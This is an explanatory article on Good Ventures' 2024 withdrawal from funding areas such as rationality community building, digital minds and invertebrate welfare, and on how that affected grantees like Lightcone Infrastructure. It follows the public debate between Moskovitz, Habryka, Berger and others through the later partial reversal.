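# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some funding areas and its effect on capacity building grantees

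## Who supplied the money and who chose the grants

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", or lines of work within a larger focus area. It published no list, but organisations that build the rationality community soon learned that their work was among them. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. They had long relied on a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, to search for grants and choose which projects to propose. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for most of the funding in the affected grantees' field.

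### From application to payment

Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy and on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends a short list of health programs backed by strong evidence. In 2023 the foundation funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's charities and for projects that might later join them. It spent about $4 million on everything else. It did not accept unsolicited requests, so a nonprofit working on AI risk that wanted Good Ventures' money had to persuade Open Philanthropy first.

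The arrangement began as a project inside GiveWell called GiveWell Labs. In an early post about it, Open Philanthropy said that the two partners would assess possible grants together and that Good Ventures would make the final decision. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but the money remained with Good Ventures.

An applicant answered an open call or approached Open Philanthropy's staff, and an investigator there studied the project. If the investigator's superiors agreed, Open Philanthropy approved the grant conditionally, told the applicant, and collected the paperwork. It then sent a formal recommendation to a funding partner, usually Good Ventures, which ran its own legal checks and approval process before paying. This last stage typically took about a month, but three to six months or longer for complicated grants.

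Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it could not legally guarantee a grant until the partner had approved it. But of the roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, more than 98 percent went through, and the grantees had cancelled or postponed the rest. Grantees could therefore reasonably treat the staff's approval as the real decision.

The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence of the staff's independence than it looks, because program officers already chose grants with the donors in mind. According to an Open Philanthropy post on its grantmaking process, for at least 90 percent of a program officer's grantmaking, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had to be able to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more about it. Within that share, up to 40 percent of the portfolio could go to grants that the two were not persuaded by. A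 further 10 percent was "discretionary" and needed only basic checks. An officer could therefore spend as much as half of a portfolio on grants that neither leader found convincing. That is a lot of freedom, but the donors' side had granted it and could take it back.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Coefficient Giving also says that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures never merged because Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise other donors once it could handle Good Ventures' giving at scale. For most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Under the new name its programs became funds that other donors can join.

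### Effective altruism, the rationality community and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Its adherents work on global poverty, farm animals and global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines these risks as risks of severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale. Advanced AI and engineered pandemics get most of the attention. Many people who work on these risks hold some form of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future matters enormously.

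The rationality community is a different network with many of the same people. It grew up around the website LessWrong. Its members study how to think clearly, and they worried about AI risk well before most academics or companies did. Rationality community building means running the websites, venues, camps and events that keep this network going. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley.

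How far the two networks feed into AI safety is partly an empirical question, and Open Philanthropy tried to answer it. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, and asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reported that a handful of influences scored highly on every measure. They included:

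- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the works of its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- the works of Peter Singer, and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wrote early and at length about AI risk

LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, were in a second tier, strong on some measures and weaker on others. So people in this work had often been involved in both movements. Respondents were also more likely to report bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings than with the rest, although some of the rationalist ones still had a fairly high net effect.

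The survey has large gaps, most of which Rose pointed out. Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked the respondents because they already thought them promising. People whom either community had driven away were mostly missing, and most of the influences that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey is decent evidence about how one funder's preferred candidates entered the field, but it cannot show how many other people the same institutions discouraged, or how many of the respondents would have entered anyway.

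### The capacity building program

Open Philanthropy's capacity building program, in full Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, paid for most of this activity. Its purpose, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, is to "increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and to help them succeed. The program was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy renamed its whole longtermist portfolio in 2023, on the grounds that AI and pandemics could threaten many people in the near future too.

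Claire Zabel, who took over the program in early 2019, explained its reasoning in a 2022 update. She thought most projects trying to make AI safer were short of suitable people who shared their goals, while money was relatively plentiful. The program aimed to bring in such people rather than make AI safer itself, because a grant that did so would help every project that later hired them. A student group, a course or a talk with a careers adviser could lead someone to change their plans and, some years later, take a job in AI safety or biosecurity.

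Each link in that chain is hard to measure. Zabel's evidence was that enough people already doing work her advisers thought promising had reported, sometimes unprompted, that the funded projects helped them significantly. This is the same kind of evidence as the 2020 survey, with the same weakness.

Zabel's confidence in these results changed how the team worked. It spent less time evaluating familiar grantees and more time inventing new ways to give money away, and it began to treat committed people's time as scarcer than money. Zabel illustrated the difference with two ways of changing someone's career. Advice from 80,000 Hours costs a moderate amount of money and takes a lot of an adviser's time. A scholarship costs far more per career changed but takes no adviser time. The advice achieves more per dollar, but the scholarship may achieve more per hour of labour.

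In May 2024 Open Philanthropy was inviting applications for a University Organizer Fellowship and for funding for career transitions, new university courses and translations of writing on AI safety and effective altruism. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, a separate call by Rose and Bergal, covered one-off events and organisations that run them. Open Philanthropy's grants database includes $1.7 million for the video producer Kurzgesagt, $315,894 for a fellowship run by Non-Trivial, $62,000 for a program called Future Academy and, in 2023, $388,890 for BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses about AI. The boundary with the separate AI program was not always clear. Two grants from around 2023 for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, appear under the AI program, though training people is what capacity building is for.

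Zabel put the program's commitments at about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, with more than $65 million already committed partway through 2022. For later years, the best public figures come from CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which studied this area of philanthropy in 2024 for a group of donors. It found that the program's grants tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fell to twice the 2021 level in 2023. These multiples can't be applied to Zabel's dollar figures, because twice $60 million is more than the $117 million that CEARCH counted for all funders together in 2023. The two must have measured different things, but both show steep growth up to 2022.

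By 2025 the program had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, an average of roughly $350,000 each, though many were much smaller. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that open calls across the longtermist portfolio turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects in 2022.

Zabel also wanted to spend more on community building focused on rationality and good reasoning, one of the projects on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more, given the right staff. Effective altruism was growing much faster than the rationality community, she wrote, even though many of the people she considered most impactful said that rationalist materials had helped them. She worried that newcomers would adopt EA beliefs without being able to criticise them. She also believed there was enough funder interest to double the program's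 giving several more times, but two years later the funder withdrew from rationality community building.

### Why grantees had few alternatives

CEARCH studied funding for what effective altruists call "meta" work (choosing causes, raising donations, recruiting people and building communities) and found that much of it depended on Good Ventures. Funders gave about $419 million to such work from 2021 to 2023, and $299 million of that, or 71 percent, came through Open Philanthropy. The three core funders, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together accounted for 82 percent.

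Even that understates the concentration, since EA Funds got a very significant part of its own money from Open Philanthropy. A group that diversified by applying there might have ended up relying indirectly on the same donor. Open Philanthropy itself had few donors to turn to besides Good Ventures. As late as March 2025, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's grants database was almost totally redundant with that of Good Ventures. Other donors had supplied about 15 percent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Its biggest joint venture with them was a fund against lead poisoning, which would not help a group that runs AI safety courses.

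Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a second large source of money. His FTX Future Fund quickly became a major funder of work on global catastrophic risks and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. FTX collapsed in late 2022 as a massive fraud came to light. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others faced demands to return what they had received; Lightcone later settled over its own FTX grants. CEARCH left FTX out of its totals because the demands for repayment made the grants more like loans.

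The collapse also changed Open Philanthropy's calculations. In March 2024, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight. Without the Future Fund, expected future funding for global catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the returns to funding are logarithmic, which means that halving total funding doubles the good done by the next dollar. By this reasoning, the loss of FTX was an argument for Open Philanthropy to give more.

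The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's stock price dropped, and had recovered about half of that loss by early 2024. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, lifted the pause early in 2023 and set a higher bar for what it would fund. Its capacity building team led the effort to invite applications from FTX grantees who had lost their funding. In March 2024, Berger planned to keep the higher bar and still roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if Open Philanthropy found enough good projects. A capacity building grantee who read that would have expected more money from Open Philanthropy.

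Elsewhere in the report, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more engaged, especially Tuna, and that their input would now be reflected in some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own. He described this as a partial return to the early days, when grant approval had consisted of an email to Tuna. He reminded readers that Open Philanthropy had only ever recommended grants and did not ultimately control the couple's money.

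Berger also regretted not objecting at the time to a capacity building grant that helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy made the grant when money looked abundant because of FTX's promises, and had since asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell the building. Berger could accept that the grant fell below a funding bar set later, but he thought it had damaged the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it, because critics could mock the building as a castle. He wanted a higher bar for spending that might look extravagant. He also planned to think about how Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA organisations, could have "a little more independence" from a community and a brand that it did not control.

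None of this was a warning that Good Ventures would drop whole lines of work. Berger called the couple's deference to staff appropriate and very welcome, and expected it to continue.

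## What Good Ventures stopped funding

That expectation lasted about three months. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some sub-causes, which it said made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy in the areas where it already worked. But by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Good Ventures wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It had already notified the grantees whose funding it was about to end.

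On 14 June, in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger relayed the news on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He added, as Good Ventures had not, that Open Philanthropy would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' limited time, energy and attention. A critic predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a judgment call.

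### How large the cut was

The areas Good Ventures left had received less than 5 percent of its funding. It gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, so the withdrawn funding was worth roughly $29 million a year at most, though the 2024 total may have differed. This estimate excludes grants that Open Philanthropy's staff might have made in new fields or to projects that failed the higher bar.

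A small share of Good Ventures' giving could still be most of one grantee's income. Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2 million in donations to get through 2026, which is roughly a third of one percent of $575 million. Good Ventures could have dropped fourteen grantees that each relied on it alone for $2 million a year and stayed under 5 percent. Grantees in this field probably did depend heavily on Good Ventures, given how much of the field's money came through Open Philanthropy.

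The 10 percent limit offered grantees no more protection, because Good Ventures could stop funding all work on invertebrates and still keep more than 90 percent of its farm animal portfolio. Berger said that the farm animal budget would not change, and that money from the abandoned strategies would go to other farm animal work. This could help a group campaigning for chickens, but not one that studies shrimp.

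### The unpublished list

Moskovitz answered questions in the forum thread but would not discuss specific decisions, because he expected that sharing more information would invite more attacks. In his post, Berger named only one excluded area, digital minds, which are possible AI systems whose interests might matter morally. Good Ventures had said it hoped other donors would take on some of the work, but commenters objected that those donors could not tell which areas had lost funding.

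Grantees, staff and later announcements make it possible to reconstruct much of the list, with varying certainty:

- Digital minds are the firmest item, since Berger named them himself. He described them as a potential new area that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so this was mostly a refusal to enter.
- Wild animal welfare and invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp and insects, are nearly as firm. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a later forum discussion, someone at the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had left both areas after supporting much of the organisation's work. Moskovitz also gave insect welfare as an example of work that he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced.
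- Rationality community building was certainly excluded, though its boundaries are unclear. Rose, a program officer on the capacity building team who had worked on several grants to Lightcone, wrote that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding it because Good Ventures had left "this broad space".
- Good Ventures had also ruled out some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, confirmed this in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He said only that Good Ventures had told staff "some time ago", so this limit may not have been part of the June decision.
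- Some macrostrategy, or research on humanity's long-run prospects, was probably closed too. Habryka could only guess so at the time. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of such work, which suggests that the guess was at least partly right.
- Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology are the weakest item. Habryka listed them, and another commenter listed gene editing without giving a source or knowing how far the exclusion went. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy confirmed it in these exchanges.

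Berger confirmed that some of the work Good Ventures was "exiting (or not entering)" was on the AI side. Habryka's own list was longer than the one above. He guessed that Good Ventures would also refuse to fund most broad public communication about AI and research on unusual problems in game theory, though he noted that Open Philanthropy had never had active programs in those fields.

### Leaving a subject or excluding a community

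When a funder leaves invertebrate welfare, it stops paying for studies of shrimp, but an organisation that also works on chickens can still apply for money for that work. The Rethink Priorities account fits this pattern. It describes the loss of money for particular lines of research and includes no complaint that Good Ventures had cut off the organisation's unrelated work. Rationality community building is harder to separate from other work because many of the people and institutions involved also work on AI safety, which Good Ventures wanted to keep funding.

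Habryka thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting" particular methods, associations and conclusions among people who shared its aims, rather than simply reducing its number of priorities. He based this on an email he had received and on what he had heard from others. He pointed out that Lightcone worked on AI safety, yet Open Philanthropy apparently could not give it a grant. He asked Good Ventures to let Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, whatever Moskovitz thought of the community around it.

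Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying about the decision. He then explained that Good Ventures had started with "a scalpel", but that he could not predict well enough which grants he would later regret. "Broad strokes were pragmatically needed", he wrote, because he could not know every grantee and could not escape responsibility for them. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it did good on balance. Habryka replied that he would not call the announcement a lie, but that it should have made the "blacklist nature" of the policy clearer. By then they roughly agreed about what Good Ventures had done, but still disagreed about whether it was a good idea.

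In Lightcone's case, the exclusion covered the institution and not just one of the topics it worked on. Lightcone's site LessWrong hosts a lot of AI safety research, some of it through the AI Alignment Forum, a related site that Lightcone also runs. If Good Ventures had left only the subject of rationality, it could have kept funding the AI safety part. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had already treated Lightcone's projects separately when it cut off everything except LessWrong. Rose considered LessWrong and the Alignment Forum strongly positive for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. Even so, there was no decision on a new grant after Good Ventures withdrew.

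The effect on AI safety groups that did only a little rationality community building is less clear. Habryka wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had told him they could not really fund a group that did any work in an excluded area, with occasional exceptions where that work was a small fraction of what the group did. He said this had affected SPARC and ESPR, two summer programs for talented students, as well as Czech groups that combined AI safety with rationality. He had also heard from other organisations that Open Philanthropy had hinted they might lose all their funding if they started work in an excluded area.

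This is second-hand evidence from a critic whose organisation had lost its funding, though he encouraged a sceptical reader to check it with the staff. If he is right, a group with a $1 million AI safety program and a $20,000 rationality workshop might have kept its grant, but only as an exception, so its managers would have had a good reason to cancel the workshop. Such a policy can change how organisations spend money that Good Ventures never withdrew, an effect the 5 percent figure would not capture. Refusing to fund only the workshop would have been a much smaller intervention.

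### Right-of-center AI policy

Habryka also claimed that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of center. On 14 November 2024 Muehlhauser posted a list of what he considered misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that most guesses he had seen about why it turned down particular applicants were wrong, and that a refusal often meant another funder would be a better fit. Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures about catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

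Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in AI policy were personally left of center, so he considered work that reached conservatives especially urgent and neglected. His team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders".

A commenter named Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures among those funders. Jason argued that when one donor matters so much to a field, people need to know what it will not fund, though Jason did not object to a donor declining work that conflicted with its values. Someone who learns that Good Ventures will not fund a niche might do more good by earning money to donate to that niche than by working in it.

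Five days later Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were far from the total aversion Habryka had described. Another commenter asked which kinds he meant and got no answer in the thread.

Muehlhauser did not think the limit should change anyone's plans much. His team had spent years looking for right-of-center projects that would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and had found only a few it thought good enough. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more such projects. He added that Good Ventures still supported plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships.

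Habryka disputed this. Other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, as Muehlhauser himself had said. Habryka therefore thought that a refusal by Good Ventures would in practice leave much less money for such work and discourage people from starting it. He also suspected that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do it well. Neither man offered figures to settle whether projects or money were scarcer. Muehlhauser was better placed to know what his team had received and turned down, but he could not count people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

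The separate discussion in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* did not resolve the matter either. One participant, whom others treated as a senior figure, replied to the broad claim with "This is false" and no further explanation. Others offered counterexamples:

- support for Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discusses development aid with conservative lawmakers
- three grants for immigration policy work at the Niskanen Center, which began as an offshoot of the libertarian movement
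- a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a center at the American Conservative Union

These grants are good evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy never funded anything associated with the right, but they are weak evidence about AI policy in the United States after June 2024, because none concerned AI and at least one was three years old by then. According to Muehlhauser's statement, which is the best guide, Good Ventures did restrict what it would fund, though less broadly than Habryka claimed, and applicants could not tell exactly where the limit was.

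In the same exchange, Habryka suggested that everyone stop saying "OP is funding" something, because Open Philanthropy might recommend a project that Good Ventures would not support. Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was already changing its wording.

### What reopened in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures had relaxed several of these limits. It was now open to supporting work on digital minds recommended by Open Philanthropy, which had not yet decided which program would handle the grants or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and in "a couple other smaller areas", such as macrostrategy. It would decide case by case in those areas until it had clearer rules. The commitment on digital minds was therefore somewhat stronger than the others, but Berger did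 not promise a budget for any area.

Berger did not name rationality community building, wild animals, invertebrates or genetic engineering. He allowed for other small areas, so some of these may have reopened. Still, people in the original thread had argued most about the exclusion of rationality community building, so he would probably have mentioned it if Good Ventures had reversed it.

He did not consider the reopening a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But an endorsement from its staff no longer showed that Good Ventures was funding a group. For example, Forethought, which studies long-run questions about AI, said in its *2025 Fundraiser* that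 Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it and was recommending it to donors in Coefficient Giving's network, but did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them.

In December 2025, two months after Berger's update, Lightcone was still telling donors that most large funders could not support it, and that it had lost many of its earlier institutional funders because of political or institutional constraints. Prospects were better for work on digital minds. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, listed Good Ventures as apparently open to funding it again, and in July 2026 Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, ran a new call for proposals (zdgroff, 2026, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*). By early December 2026, no public announcement had surfaced that Good Ventures would again fund rationality community building.

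## Why Good Ventures withdrew, and the objections

Good Ventures' announcement gave two reasons for leaving these areas: its leaders did not have enough time and energy for them, and it hoped other donors would step in. In the forum thread, Moskovitz added that he felt responsible for what his money supported. Critics inferred that he and Tuna were mainly protecting their reputation, and he only partly agreed. Almost everything public about the couple's thinking comes from Moskovitz, so Tuna's reasons may have differed.

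### Limited attention

Good Ventures had added many focus areas over the previous couple of years because it was working toward a "spend-down" rate of giving, fast enough to use up the fortune. It wrote that it had taken on too much and had not planned properly for the time each new cause would take. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" to, and accepted that this very likely meant giving up significant opportunities to do good.

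This reasoning assumes that each area takes some of the donors' attention, even when Open Philanthropy's staff do the work, and that the donors have less attention to spare than money. Moskovitz had never been convinced by insect welfare. It cost little, but it competed with work on chickens, cows and pigs, and the number of similar small farm animal areas was growing. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to "take the wheel". He contrasted this with the couple's national political work, which he firmly believed in despite his anxiety about retribution.

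If he was right about the burdens, it makes sense that Good Ventures would cut areas that made up less than 5 percent of its giving. Dropping ten small programs could free up a lot of attention, even though it saves little money.

One commenter called the explanation a euphemism and asked why digital minds needed more attention than technical AI safety. Habryka guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz did not think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all the excluded areas were valuable, at least in expectation. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Good Ventures had already said it wanted to keep the strategies its leaders believed in most.

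Good Ventures had relied on Open Philanthropy for years to choose grants, so it is less clear why Open Philanthropy could not take on these burdens. Moskovitz answered that he had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust by default, and that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. The shortage of time therefore mattered so much partly because he no longer trusted his advisers enough to leave the grants to them.

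Another commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow a legally independent organisation with a large lump sum. The organisation would choose its own grants, and Good Ventures could say that it did not control the decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive because outsiders would still hold the donors responsible for whatever the money eventually funded.

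Moskovitz gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial former district attorney of San Francisco. Many people in the city believed that Moskovitz and Tuna had supported Boudin, and resented them for it. Moskovitz said that he had not voted for Boudin, and that the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. The couple published a clarification, but it helped only a little.

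The example is decent evidence that the public ignores the details of who paid for what. But Boudin was a politician in a bitter local fight, and an endowment that funded shrimp studies might never attract that kind of anger. One supporter of the endowment agreed that it would not protect the donors' reputation, but still wanted it as a second source of money. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if nothing else produced a real variety of funders.

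Habryka doubted that donors had to defend everything they funded. He pointed out that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, and the public mostly puts up with it. He thought Moskovitz could give money to things he considered good and would end up more respected. The comparison isn't very good, because grantees, unlike yachts, host conferences and publish opinions. It also applies only if Moskovitz's discomfort came from what other people thought, and Moskovitz said that much of it did not.

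### Responsibility for what the money supports

Moskovitz complained that everyone else had framed the debate as about reputation. He no longer wanted to wake up to find someone he loathed being given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He did not name the person. A donor could object to this even if no journalist ever found out about the grant.

He blamed the rationality community's habit of "decoupling", which means judging a person's claim or work separately from their other views. A rationalist who decouples might invite someone with offensive opinions about race to speak about prediction markets, because they think the talk should be judged on its own merits. Moskovitz thought this had become a kind of purity test, in which the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. He wrote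 that he could not choose effective altruism's norms but could choose "whether I fuel it". He suggested that rationalists find funders who sincerely shared their approach, which he thought would make their community stronger.

Habryka replied that decoupling did not mean bringing everyone "into the fold", and that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected. He wanted a judgment based on AI risk, not unconditional money. He said that if the community had the faults Moskovitz described, they would show up as a lack of impact. He also argued that any good platform carries people its owner dislikes. He had found many LessWrong users despicable, but saw his job as letting readers make up their own minds.

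Better evidence about Lightcone's impact would probably not have settled the disagreement, because Moskovitz had already conceded that funding the community might do good on balance and still did not want to be responsible for it. He told Habryka that he had long accepted he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own". Habryka was asking what a grant would achieve, while Moskovitz was also asking what he was willing to fund. A donor gets to decide the second question, though grantees may reasonably want to know the answer before they build an organisation around the money.

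### The speakers at Manifest

Readers connected these remarks with Manifest (2024), a festival about forecasting and prediction markets held at Lightcone's Lighthaven campus from 7 to 9 June, five days before Berger's post. On 16 June The Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism.

The article cannot have caused the withdrawal, because Good Ventures had announced it two days earlier and had told the affected grantees before that. The festival probably didn't cause it either, unless Good Ventures decided within a few days. But the most controversial speaker, the political writer Richard Hanania, had also attended the first Manifest in September 2023, so Moskovitz could have formed his view much earlier.

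In the thread, a commenter asked whether Moskovitz meant Hanania, and objected that Manifest was not much more of a rationalist event than an EA one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in "guest" spaces. He called a forum post from the week before a stark example, but did not say which post he meant.

In *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024), the organiser who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests defended his choices. He had looked for notable people with something interesting to say, and cared less whether they had "skeletons in their closet". He found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful but thought his longer writing showed he was more than a provocateur. He also argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, since somebody has to take the other side of a bet. The organisers had worried beforehand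 that they had invited too many controversial guests, and he had tried to balance them with people who were "warm, kind and gracious".

A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank replied that he stayed away from Manifest because of these guests and did not want to help balance them out. He apologised for misdescribing one of Hanania's essays but did not change his mind about the festival. One attendee admitted that Hanania says offensive things about race but still wanted him there, partly because he challenges his own right-leaning readers on subjects such as factory farming. This attendee would rather lose the forecaster than exclude Hanania. Both openness and exclusion can therefore keep away people whom others consider worth having.

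A pseudonymous visitor gave a harsher account in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024). The visitor enjoyed most of Manifest and two neighbouring events, but counted eight special guests associated with eugenics or with "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited differences between races. The visitor wanted effective altruism to separate itself more clearly from rationalism. A member of the Lighthaven team called the Guardian article a hit piece and objected to the visitor's sweeping use of the word "racist". The team member wrote that Lighthaven had rented its venue to a customer and given that customer wide freedom to choose speakers.

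That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Lightcone picked the speakers, but a weaker one to Moskovitz, who objected to supporting a community that accepts such people even when someone else invites them.

Some participants thought that the discussion of platforms and reputation avoided the real subject, racism. *Responses to Manifest are not about Manifest* argues that the objectors feared that minorities would feel unwelcome in effective altruism and that racism was returning more widely, and that they cared little about one invitation. Yarrow Bouchard applied a similar argument to the funding decision in a May 2025 comment on the EA Forum post *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Bouchard believed that Moskovitz cut ties mainly because he considered the rationalists' views and actions racist, and that people often mention reputation only to avoid an exhausting argument about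 race.

Bouchard admitted that he knew little of the background and might have misread both men. The theory fits Moskovitz's comment about paying for a platform better than a theory about press coverage does. But Moskovitz did not give racism as his reason in the surviving exchanges, and the theory could not explain why Good Ventures also stopped funding work on shrimp and wild animals.

### Reputation

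In the comment where he called limited capacity a euphemism, Habryka guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz cared a lot about whether work might harm their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz answered that this was "basically right", but that these problems affected the whole movement as well as the couple. He gave the example of research on digital minds, which could make people think that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He considered that only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

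Readers took this as an admission that the decision was about public relations. Moskovitz withdrew the comment because he thought everyone had misunderstood it. He had meant to agree with the second half of Habryka's guess, about burdens other than harm to his reputation, and he listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as tighter limits on him than money. Habryka said he had never meant public relations alone. Moskovitz also denied that he was arguing against research on digital minds, which he considered morally important. He wanted another funder to pay for it and to help with the intellectual and public side of the work. After more paraphrases, he wrote that speaking up had been a mistake, and he apologised for his frustration.

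Despite his retraction, he never said that reputation played no part, and his *Terminator* example is about public perception, whatever one calls it. It is therefore fair to say that reputation was one of his reasons, but it was other people who inferred that it was the main one.

A commenter objected that cutting these areas would not help much with bad press, because most or all of the previous year's negative coverage of effective altruism had concerned things that Good Ventures would keep funding, especially AI risk, or things like FTX and billionaire philanthropy in general. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations and that fewer unusual projects would mean less trouble. Habryka said that fewer such projects would also mean less positive attention.

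The objection is strong if Good Ventures was reacting to particular articles, but weaker if it withdrew as a precaution. Journalists had little reason to write about digital minds while hardly anyone was funding the subject, and another commenter easily imagined a story about millions spent on the welfare of robots that do not exist yet.

An animal welfare supporter argued that the most valuable animal projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, could find funders only because effective altruists had once been willing to look strange. Early work on wild animals had sounded odd too, the supporter said, but the main organisation in that field now looked to outsiders like an ordinary research group. On this view, a funder that avoids embarrassment will miss some ideas that would have become respectable later.

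### Habryka's account in 2025

In April 2025 Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Habryka for the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. His main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be good and also pose an obviously low risk to the donors' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

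Suppose a program officer found an excellent project that would take an hour to explain to the donors, but could not get that hour with them. Habryka's theory predicts that the officer would turn the project down and choose one that needed no explanation. Grantees would then lose money in areas that Good Ventures had never formally left.

Statements from Berger and Moskovitz support some of this. Berger's higher bar for grants that needed the donors' attention fits the theory. In the 2024 thread, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a "chilling effect", though he was relying on Habryka's impression of the staff. He had not intended this effect and promised to reduce it if he could. But the claim that staff had no way to argue for exceptions rests on Habryka's word, and the hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided". They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own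 episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

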